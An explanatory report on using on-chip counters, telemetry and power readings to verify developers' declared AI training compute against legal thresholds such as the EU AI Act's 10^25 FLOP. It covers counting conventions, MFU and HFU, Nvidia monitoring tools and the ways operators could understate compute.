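# On-Chip Metering and Telemetry for Verifying Declared AI Workloads

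## Why anyone would want AI chips to report what they do

On-chip metering is a proposed way to check how much computation went into an AI model. Chips would count the operations they perform and send the count to someone other than their owner. Telemetry is a broader term for the readings a chip or machine reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Both matter to governments because some AI laws impose duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set number of operations, and developers currently report their own operation counts.

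### Chips, clusters and operations

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. A single accelerator would take centuries to train a leading model, so developers link many into a cluster, with connections fast enough for the chips to exchange intermediate results during training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions training systems of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

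Training produces a model. The cluster runs text, images or other data through the model, works out how wrong the output was, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the model afterwards. The parameters stay the same, and the chips compute a reply to each request. The same accelerator can do either job.

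A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP is a count of work done, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take 989 trillion FLOP/s as the peak rate of an H100 and assume, in their worked examples, that a chip achieves half its peak. At that rate 10,000 H100s would get through 10^25 operations in about 23 days, and through 10^26 in a little under eight months. A cluster of 100,000 would need just over two days for 10^25. (These are model operations, the ones training requires on paper; the chips may execute more.)

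Lawmakers chose this count because it is convenient. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, which the European Commission considers reasonably easy for a developer to estimate, though it concedes that this is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Computing power also depends on physical equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, and that governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. Data and algorithms have neither property because anyone can copy them.

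### The thresholds, and who supplies the number

The main compute threshold in force is 10^25 FLOP, set by the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than that in total is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

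According to the European Commission, the provider itself should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. One accepted method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak rate and their average utilisation. Another uses the model's design; for many large language models, the usual approximation is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. With either method, the estimate needs to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's own best judgement. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that had actually passed 10^25.

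The Commission can press for more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. It first used its power to demand information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes those requests as covering safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data, and does not list compute figures among the subjects. A provider could be fined for reporting a false compute figure, but only if someone had evidence that it was false.

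The threshold itself is disputed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one. The Commission can raise it without new legislation but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, even though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to pass it. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the duties for the largest models on their original timetable. The threshold still appeared to be 10^25 in early December.

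US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set a reporting threshold for large clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute.

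States have passed laws instead. *United States*, Tam's November 2026 survey of frontier AI rules, lists California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in effect since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The California statute, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the New York bill used the same figure when the legislature first passed it that year. The developer determines whether its model qualifies. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, but an auditor who works from a company's own logs still relies on those logs being accurate.

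Three AI bills were under discussion in Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Any such regime needs a rule for deciding whom it covers, and size of training is an obvious candidate. Anthropic's competing proposal, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover a developer only if it trains very large models and also has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research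 spending above $1 billion.

Only developers measure the computation covered by the thresholds that have taken effect. Ansari found that oversight relies on self-reported compute in the EU, the US and the UK, where a government institute tests models by voluntary agreement. Ansari also found that none of the three has an independent technical way to check that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Heim and colleagues add that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they report.

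A measured count of training compute would matter most under a future rule that capped training instead of only requiring paperwork, because whoever reported the number would have a strong reason to report a low one. It would also matter for models near the current legal threshold and for undisclosed training runs. It would not change the legal position of a company whose models are already known to be far above the threshold.

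### Where the idea of asking the chips came from

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit published an early and influential proposal for using evidence from the hardware itself to verify rules about large training runs. Accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a "training transcript", a record detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the declared run had produced those snapshots. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards, because a verifier can't check chips it doesn't know about.

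In 2024 Heim and colleagues turned from chips to the companies that rent them out. They argued that these cloud providers could use data they already collect for billing and maintenance to tell a regulator what kind of work a customer was doing and how much computation it took. The same year Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined mechanisms built into the accelerator itself, including a "fixed set" design in which a chip communicates at high speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance. According to Ansari, RAND also noted that an H100 already contains performance counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which engineers put there for debugging. Adapting these counters for regulation would be cheaper than designing new circuits, but they were never meant to resist tampering by an owner who wants low readings.

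Some of the interest comes from people who want lighter rules. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might have less need to ban chip exports if they could see what the exported chips were doing, and that this would give chip makers a commercial reason to build in reporting. They add that governments might require extremely high confidence before easing a ban. Rival developers could also benefit. A company that suspects its competitors of cheating on a safety rule has a reason to cheat too, and reliable evidence that they are complying weakens that reason.

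### How much, and of what kind

Applying a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP requires knowing both how much computation ran and whether it was training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at half its peak for a year completes about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, sixteen times the old American threshold. The owner might have trained nothing and spent the year answering users' requests with a finished model, or might have spent a tenth of the time training a single new model, which would then exceed both thresholds. Even a perfect meter could not distinguish these cases if it reported only the annual total.

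It is equally unhelpful to know what kind of work chips are doing but not how much. Universities and small firms train models every day, and nearly all of those runs fall far below any threshold.

O'Gara and colleagues name the two tasks separately because they need different equipment. Compute accounting measures how much computation a chip performs. The chip would carry a meter for clock cycles or another measure of activity, and would sign each reading with a private key unique to that device, so that anyone with the matching public key could confirm which chip produced it. Workload classification identifies whether the work is AI and, if so, which stage of a model's life it belongs to. It relies on patterns of activity, such as many accelerators all running at a steady high rate and exchanging data in ways typical of training.

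Heim and colleagues distinguish workload accounting and classification from detailed workload verification, which would establish facts about the model or its data, for example that the training set contained no material on building weapons, or that the developer ran a particular safety test. Detailed verification is much harder to do discreetly. They judge that a cloud provider could probably manage accounting and classification with information it already holds, but would need direct access to the customer's code and data to verify the detailed properties. Much of the appeal of metering and telemetry is that they could give a regulator the two facts needed to apply a threshold without showing anyone the model.

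The two tasks also fail in different ways. A developer can defeat classification by mixing irrelevant computation into a training run until its pattern is hard to recognise. Accounting fails if the developer splits the run across several data centres or cloud companies, because nobody sees the total even though every meter reads correctly. The line between training and inference is also not always clear. The European Commission counts the computation spent generating private synthetic training data towards a model's training total, although the chip is running inference when it generates that data.

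### Who watches whom

A reading's value depends largely on who controls the machine it came from. Proposals for metering cover three quite different situations.

In the easiest case, a cloud provider watches a tenant. The provider owns the chips, the network and the building, while the tenant controls only the software. The provider knows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, which is enough to put an upper limit on the computation the tenant could have done. An H100 at the peak rate given above would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations, so a tenant who rented a million H100-hours cannot have trained a model of that size on them at that precision, whatever code it ran. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would keep a running total of chip-hours for each customer, with warnings at set fractions of a threshold, but each provider sees only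 its own machines.

A regulator is in a worse position when the company it watches owns its chips. The company runs the software that reads the counters, may be able to alter it, and decides which machines to mention. Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced research takes place inside the largest data-centre companies or in close partnership with them, so the supposedly independent record keeper is often the developer itself or a firm with a large stake in it. They would apply the same record-keeping duties to a company's internal use of its chips. But the regulator can fine a company for a false statement, and the company's employees can report one. Ansari thinks the existing counters may work for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, but considers them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat.

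The hardest case is one state checking another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider agreements about the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, where the government being checked may be determined to hide a violation. No court can fine that government, and it can assign a national laboratory to defeat a meter. A state that buys foreign chips may also fear that a reporting circuit is a channel for espionage or a hidden off-switch, and will want proof that it is neither.

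According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must check that the declared uses of AI chips were as described and that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. On-chip meters can help check the declared uses and account for the capacity of known sites. They cannot reveal a data centre that nobody has listed, so Baker and colleagues would add national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower protection, as well as devices outside the chip such as power meters and network taps. They expect the technical methods, both on and off the chip, to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced considerably. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner, though how much would depend on the loyalty of the people involved.

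## What counts as an operation

A developer's declaration and a chip's own count can both be correct and still differ by a third or more, because the operations in a training run can be counted in several ways. Peak capacity is the number of operations the chips would have completed at their published top speed over the whole period. Hardware operations are the ones the chips executed, including repeats. Model operations are the ones the training calculation requires, excluding repeats.

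No run gets close to peak capacity. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that parts of each chip sit idle while data moves through memory or an earlier calculation finishes. It puts model operations in language-model training at 20% to 60% of peak.

### Six operations per parameter per token, or eight

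The usual formula for model operations is 6 × parameters × tokens, where the six combines the operations from two passes. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. This takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the chips work out how each parameter contributed to the error and how to change it, which takes about twice as many operations, or four.

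The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chips discard activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they execute 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 operations per parameter per token, although training requires only six and the extra two don't improve the model. The hardware count is then a third higher than the model count. If the chips recompute only some of the activations, they execute between six and eight operations per parameter per token.

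The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. This work grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and the formula would be less accurate for a run that used mostly very long texts.

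A larger error can come from the parameter count. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, so most parameters aren't used for that token. Erben and colleagues would count only the active ones. A model might have a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for any token, and be trained on 10 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3 × 10^24 operations, under the EU's threshold of 10^25, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25. The European Commission avoids the problem by offering the formula only for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.

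### Two utilisation figures

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the rate of model operations divided by the peak rate of the chips. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) uses the rate of hardware operations instead. A run with full recomputation and an MFU of 30% has an HFU of 40%.

Calculating MFU requires knowing how many tokens the cluster processed and how many operations the model needs for each, whereas HFU depends only on what the chips executed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that HFU is easier for an outsider with limited access to measure. They add that the difference between MFU and HFU becomes very important when estimating the size of a workload in model operations.

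The hardware-based estimate is chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation. It gives model operations if the utilisation is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) and hardware operations if it is hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU). The Commission's version uses the average "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether this means MFU or HFU.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at an MFU of 40%. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the cluster performs about 3.96 × 10^18 model operations a second and about 3.1 × 10^25 over the whole run. That would be enough to train a dense model of 400 billion parameters on roughly 12.8 trillion tokens. The two formulas therefore agree if the developer's figures are right. If the run uses full recomputation, its HFU is about 53%.

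| Total for the same 90-day run | Operations | Days to reach 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model operations | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29 |
| Hardware operations, full recomputation | 4.1 × 10^25 | 22 |
| Peak capacity at 16 bits | 7.7 × 10^25 | 12 |

An inspector who stopped this run on day 25 would find that the chips had executed more than 10^25 operations, but the developer could truthfully reply that the model had not yet reached 10^25.

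Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. That difference is slightly larger than the effect of full recomputation, so a regulator cannot tell from a mismatch between a developer's two figures how much the chips recomputed. A poor guess at utilisation could equally explain it. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both estimates, since a large gap could expose undercounting. If a regulator can ask for only one, they prefer the hardware-based estimate because it reveals less about the model's design and training data.

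### Number formats

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, which is how it stores a number in bits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peaks of Nvidia's A100: 19.5 trillion operations a second in the 32-bit format fp32, 312 trillion in the 16-bit format fp16, and 624 trillion in int8, which stores whole numbers in 8 bits.

The number format barely changes how many multiplications and additions a training step needs, but it changes how long they take, so it matters whenever someone infers operations from time. A verifier who knew only that 10,000 H100s had run for 90 days might assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, and estimate 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had used an 8-bit format, which typically doubles the peak rate, the same utilisation would mean 6.2 × 10^25. The format also changes upper limits,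 because the 2.8 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 operations at 16 bits fall to about 1.4 million at 8 bits.

Most training mixes number formats. Erben and colleagues consider it enough to use the peak rate for the format of the matrix multiplications, since these account for nearly all the work. They consider it harder to count operations when two jobs share a chip, such as training in a 16-bit format and inference in an 8-bit one, because the usual utilisation readings do not separate them. They advise applying the peak rate of the smallest format to everything, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to miss a large run.

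The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. There is a reasonable case for this, at least for the more common formats. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in fp32 performs only marginally better than one trained in fp16 with the same number of operations. Weighting operations by bits would therefore lower a developer's count for a change that saves money and barely reduces capability.

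The rule is harder to apply to extreme number formats. BitNet, a design whose parameters take one bit each, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the standard formula might fall to 0.16 for such a model. But they get that number by dividing six by a ratio of energy use, and an addition that uses little energy is still an operation, so a plain count of operations would fall much less.

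Integer formats also raise a legal question. US Executive Order 14110 covered "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations alone. A developer who trained in int8 could argue that, on a literal reading of the Act, much of the run does not count toward the EU threshold. The Commission's instruction to count all operations equally suggests that it does, but the instruction refers to floating-point precision and does not mention integers.

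### Zeros and lost work

Some chips can run faster by skipping multiplications by zero. In Nvidia's "2:4" sparsity pattern, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, so including the skipped multiplications doubles the operation count. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters. They warn that an estimate based on chip time also needs the right peak rate for sparse work.

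A meter would count operations that contribute nothing to the finished model, including those repeated after hardware failures and those used in discarded experiments. When a chip breaks down during training, the developer typically restarts from the last saved copy of the model, and the cluster repeats the work it had done since then. Erben and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a hardware failure about every half hour. The amount of repeated work seems to be modest, however. During the training of Llama 3, failures about every three hours reduced MFU by an estimated 1%. Discarded experiments can use far more operations. Developers test ideas on smaller runs before the main one, and sometimes abandon a branch of training altogether.

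### The European Union's counting rules

An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines settles many of these questions for EU law. It uses two definitions of training compute. For a model below the systemic-risk category, the provider counts computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. To check whether a model has reached 10^25 operations, the provider must use a broader cumulative total, which generally covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment.

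| Work | In the cumulative total? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Need not count |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | Need not count |
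| Training a parent model used for distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | Need not count |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | Need not count |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not count |

As the last row shows, recomputed activations need not count, so a provider using the Commission's hardware formula to calculate the legal total should use MFU. Using HFU by mistake would overstate the worked run at 4.1 × 10^25. The excess is a quarter of that figure, which is still within the 30% margin of error the Commission allows. The guidelines also expect providers to document their assumptions, and that record may be more useful than the figure itself to anyone who later has a meter reading to compare.

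The guidelines do not mention work lost when a cluster crashes. Under the general rule, it probably does not count toward the total, because the lost steps did not affect the final model.

Discarded synthetic data can add substantially to the operation count. For example, a developer might use a model to write its own training text and keep one sample in ten. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. For every token kept, the developer has therefore used about 20 operations per parameter on generation and six on training. A provider who applied the standard formula only to the kept tokens would report less than a quarter of the total.

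Whether to count synthetic data generation was one of the harder choices in the rules. Erben and colleagues had argued for excluding reusable synthetic data because it resembles text written by people, developers can use it for many models, and an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset were generated or which model generated them. They acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the preamble and exempted only public synthetic data, partly because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

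Post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, also counts, and the number of operations it takes varies enormously with the method. Erben and colleagues estimate that preference tuning of AllenAI's Tülu 405B, which taught the model from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and the attempts can take many more operations than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. The Commission's annex does not name reinforcement learning, but its general rule seems to cover the attempts, and Erben and colleagues would also count them.

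The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and its website listed no newer version at the start of May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives 10^23 as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but gives two different dates and describes no change in the counting method. The threshold may change before the method does. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. The counting rules are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's explanatory web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

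### From a meter reading to a legal total

The EU's threshold therefore covers model operations plus the operations used to generate private synthetic data. The American wording is less clear. The revoked executive order applied to models trained "using" more than 10^26 operations, which could mean every operation the chips executed. On that reading, a run of 8 × 10^25 model operations with full recomputation would have exceeded the threshold, at about 1.07 × 10^26 operations.

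Kimpson and colleagues note that every operation a chip executes uses energy, whether or not the training required it, so a power meter's reading includes unnecessary operations too. A counter inside the chip has the same limitation if it registers each operation as it happens, because it counts a recomputed activation like any other arithmetic.

For a single training job on a dense model, the conversion is simple once the verifier knows how much the chips repeated. If they recomputed a share *r* of the forward pass, then

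model operations = hardware operations × 6 / (6 + 2*r*)

The model total is three-quarters of the hardware total with full recomputation (*r* = 1) and about 86% with half. Before applying the formula, the verifier has to subtract work lost in crashes and anything else the chips did, such as evaluations or answering users. Afterwards, it has to add computation done elsewhere, for example on a cluster that generated the training data months earlier. If the meter records chip time or energy, the verifier also needs to know the number format to convert the reading into operations. The verifier would have to get most of this information from the operator.

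An operator might declare a run of 10^25 model operations on chips that executed 1.5 × 10^25 hardware operations. Full recomputation would account for 1.33 × 10^25 of these. The remaining 1.7 × 10^24 might be crashes and safety tests, or it might be another model. The operator may also have lied about recomputing. If the chips had enough memory to keep all their activations, the declared run needed only 10^25 hardware operations, and the operator could have used the other 5 × 10^24 for something else. Two such declarations would leave room for a secret run of 10^25 operations.

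Scher and Thiergart note that this gap could hide illicit computation. It matters less, they say, where a verifier can show that the chips were physically unable to join a large training run, for instance because the connections between groups of chips were too slow, since the efficiency of the declared work then makes no difference. Where the chips could have joined one, the verifier needs an independent estimate of how efficiently the declared job should run, so that an operator can't explain away surplus computation as recomputation. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, which they describe as estimating the best MFU the operator could have achieved for a given workload and cluster.

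## How a chip could count its own operations

Calculating a legal total from hardware operations requires a count of those operations. The telemetry that operators usually collect does not include this count, but Nvidia's data-centre chips contain circuits that let an operator calculate a reasonably good one.

### What chips report now

The simplest source of readings is NVML, Nvidia's standard software interface for GPU telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of its signals once a second.

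| Signal | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which the chip was running any program |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | Amount of memory that programs have reserved |
| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| Processor clock | Speed of the units that do the arithmetic |
| Memory clock | Speed of the memory |
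| PCIe data sent | Data leaving over PCIe, the connection to the rest of the server |
| PCIe data received | Data arriving over the same connection |

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these signals, and reading them did not measurably slow the work. None of them counts operations. A GPU utilisation of 100% means only that some program was running throughout, and the arithmetic units may have spent most of that time waiting for data. Power draw is a better indicator of the amount of arithmetic, but the energy per operation depends on the number format and on how far the data travels.

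Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a tool for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, provides more detailed performance counters. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model happens in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add the results. An H100 has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors, each with tensor cores and a set of slower general-purpose cores. DCGM reports the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. It also reports how busy the memory was and how many bytes crossed PCIe and NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Memory and link traffic can help show what kind of job is running, but a chip can move a lot of data while doing little arithmetic. Another DCGM counter gives the share of cycles in which a multiprocessor had work assigned. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) notes that this includes cycles spent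 waiting for memory.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia staff (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026), calculates utilisation by multiplying the share of cycles in which a chip's tensor cores are busy by its current clock speed as a share of the maximum. The clock speed matters because a slower clock means fewer cycles per second. Suppose an H100's tensor cores are busy in half of all cycles while the clock runs at 1,350 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for 16-bit tensor work. Utilisation is then 0.5 × 1,350 / 1,830, or about 37%. The chip's published peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s (132 multiprocessors × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second), so it is executing about 365 trillion operations a second. Adding up such readings over a whole run gives a count of hardware operations.

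That count is uncertain mainly because the counter does not record the number format. If the job used 8-bit arithmetic, the same readings would mean 730 trillion FLOP/s. The operator could say which formats the job used, but part of the count would then depend on the operator's word.

Padding causes a smaller error. GPU software splits a large matrix multiplication into tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which the chip multiplies like other numbers. For square matrices at least 4,096 wide, with a width divisible by 128, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2% to 3% to the number of operations on average and about 9% at most. The counter also misses work on the general-purpose cores. This matters little in ordinary training because matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer. An operator could try to hide training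 on the general-purpose cores, but those cores do only 256 32-bit operations per multiprocessor per cycle, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' rate for 16-bit operations.

DCGM can take readings as often as every 100 milliseconds without slowing the job. Each clock reading records a constantly changing speed at a single moment, but in a 50-minute test, even readings 30 seconds apart kept the error within 0.22 percentage points.

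In controlled tests of 500 random 16-bit matrix multiplications on an H100, the utilisation estimate was off by 1.9 percentage points on average, and by 0.06 after Pedersen and colleagues corrected for padding. In real training, the hardware estimate agreed less closely with the MFU reported by the training software. Their correlation across 608 jobs on H100s was only 0.53, rising to 0.78 when the researchers excluded 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted. For one of the excluded jobs, which ran on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54% while the counters indicated 26%. The software had overstated the model's operations about threefold, and the corrected MFU was 18%.

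Agreement was closer for large jobs, the ones compute thresholds are meant for. In every group of jobs with 768 GPUs or more, the average difference was under five percentage points. For the 1,024-GPU jobs it was 4.1 points on an average MFU of 35%, or about 12% of the operations. That is well within the 30% margin the European Commission allows for a declared figure. But these were Nvidia's own research jobs, and nobody running them had a reason to distort the readings.

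Profiling tools come closer to a true count. Nsight Compute, which Nvidia makes for programmers who are tuning their code, counts individual arithmetic instructions. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, used these counts to calculate

FLOP = 2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions

where a fused multiply-add is a single instruction that does both. A tensor-core instruction covers a whole block of numbers, so *Pagoda* multiplied the tensor counts by 2,048 for the generation of chip it used. This level of detail is far too slow for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system in which Nsight Compute added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. At that rate a one-day job would take between 13 and 54 days, although a verifier might still profile a few minutes of a run as a spot check.

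AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has a similar interface called ROCm SMI. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), both companies' interfaces report whole-board power more than once a second. *PowerSensor3* (2025) mentions researchers who read an AMD MI250X every 10 milliseconds, but notes that few studies have reported on the accuracy of AMD's sensor. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) appears to be among the first to examine on-chip and off-chip sensors together for the MI250X and MI300. These readings are in watts and joules, so a verifier checking a mixed fleet would need a separate conversion into operations for each type of chip.

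### How accurate the power readings are

Power readings can serve as a check on the other counters, because an owner who falsified one would have to keep the other consistent with it. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the readings of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations. For the 20 or so cards they had physical access to, they also connected an external meter between the power supply and the GPU, switched an artificial load on and off at controlled intervals, and compared the two sets of readings.

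Yang and colleagues found that power readings were off by roughly 5%, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. Nvidia's documentation listed an accuracy of within 5 watts. Each card's error followed a nearly straight line, so a card that read low at one power level also read low at others. A verifier who calibrated a card once against an external meter could correct most of this error.

Timing caused larger errors. The A100 and H100 update their instantaneous power reading every 100 milliseconds, but the reading averages only 25 of those milliseconds and misses any change in power during the other 75. When the load on an A100 repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in the energy estimate had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays to shift the load relative to the sensor brought this below 5%. A training run lasts for weeks and is unlikely to stay synchronised with the sensor,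 so most of the timing error should average out. An operator could try to schedule the heaviest work when the sensor is not measuring, but Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to synchronise with the sensor.

The GH200, the one newer chip in the test, did worse. It combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, and it measured the GPU's power for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds. Its "instant" GPU reading also included the processor's power. The test did not include Blackwell, the generation after the H100, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to those chips.

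Many data-centre GPUs also keep a running total of energy used, in millijoules, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it to the standard power reading, which averages over a second and misses short bursts. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the total as exact for its purposes and reports that Blackwell server cards have the counter. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) calls simple use of it unreliable on the A100 and H100, because the power sensor is active only a quarter of the time. That objection relies on tests by Yang and colleagues, which covered the power readings but not the energy counter, so they don't show whether the counter uses the same intermittent samples.

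### Adapting the existing counters

Ansari distinguishes three designs for a meter that regulators could use: existing performance counters adapted for the purpose, small metering blocks spread across the chip, and a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure. A single matrix multiplication shows how they differ. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. An H100 at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 254,000 clock cycles, or 0.14 milliseconds.

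The training software sends the multiplication to the GPU, which divides it into tiles and assigns them to the multiprocessors. An existing counter circuit adds up the cycles in which the tensor cores are busy. After 100 milliseconds, the monitoring software reads the share of cycles that were busy, which is 0.14% if the chip did nothing else. It multiplies this share by the peak rate and by the 100 milliseconds, which again gives 137 billion operations, plus a few per cent for padding, and adds the result to a running total.

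A regulatory version would need to store that total where the owner cannot reset it. The chip maker could do this in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. In the version RAND describes, a licence would also set a maximum count for the chip.

Counting clock cycles would be simpler. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware meter for chips that stop working when their licence runs out. The example licence grants one chip 10^15 cycles. An H100 at 1,830 MHz would use these up in a little over six days, and could do at most 5.4 × 10^20 16-bit operations in that time. The sample multiplication would use at least 254,000 cycles. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can track them and the firmware could detect tampering by comparing several clocks on the same chip. However, the allowance falls just as fast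 while the arithmetic units wait for data, so the meter gives only an upper limit on the number of operations.

Neither version records the number format. The tensor-core version also misses arithmetic on the general-purpose cores. A counter restricted to floating-point units would miss training in integer formats such as int8, so O'Gara and colleagues list the integer units as a separate item to meter. A total for the chip also doesn't show which job the multiplication belonged to.

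### Metering blocks spread over the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small new circuits, called "security blocks", into the chip. Each would carry out a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or directing data between parts of the chip. The blocks are meant to disable unlicensed chips, which requires them to measure use.

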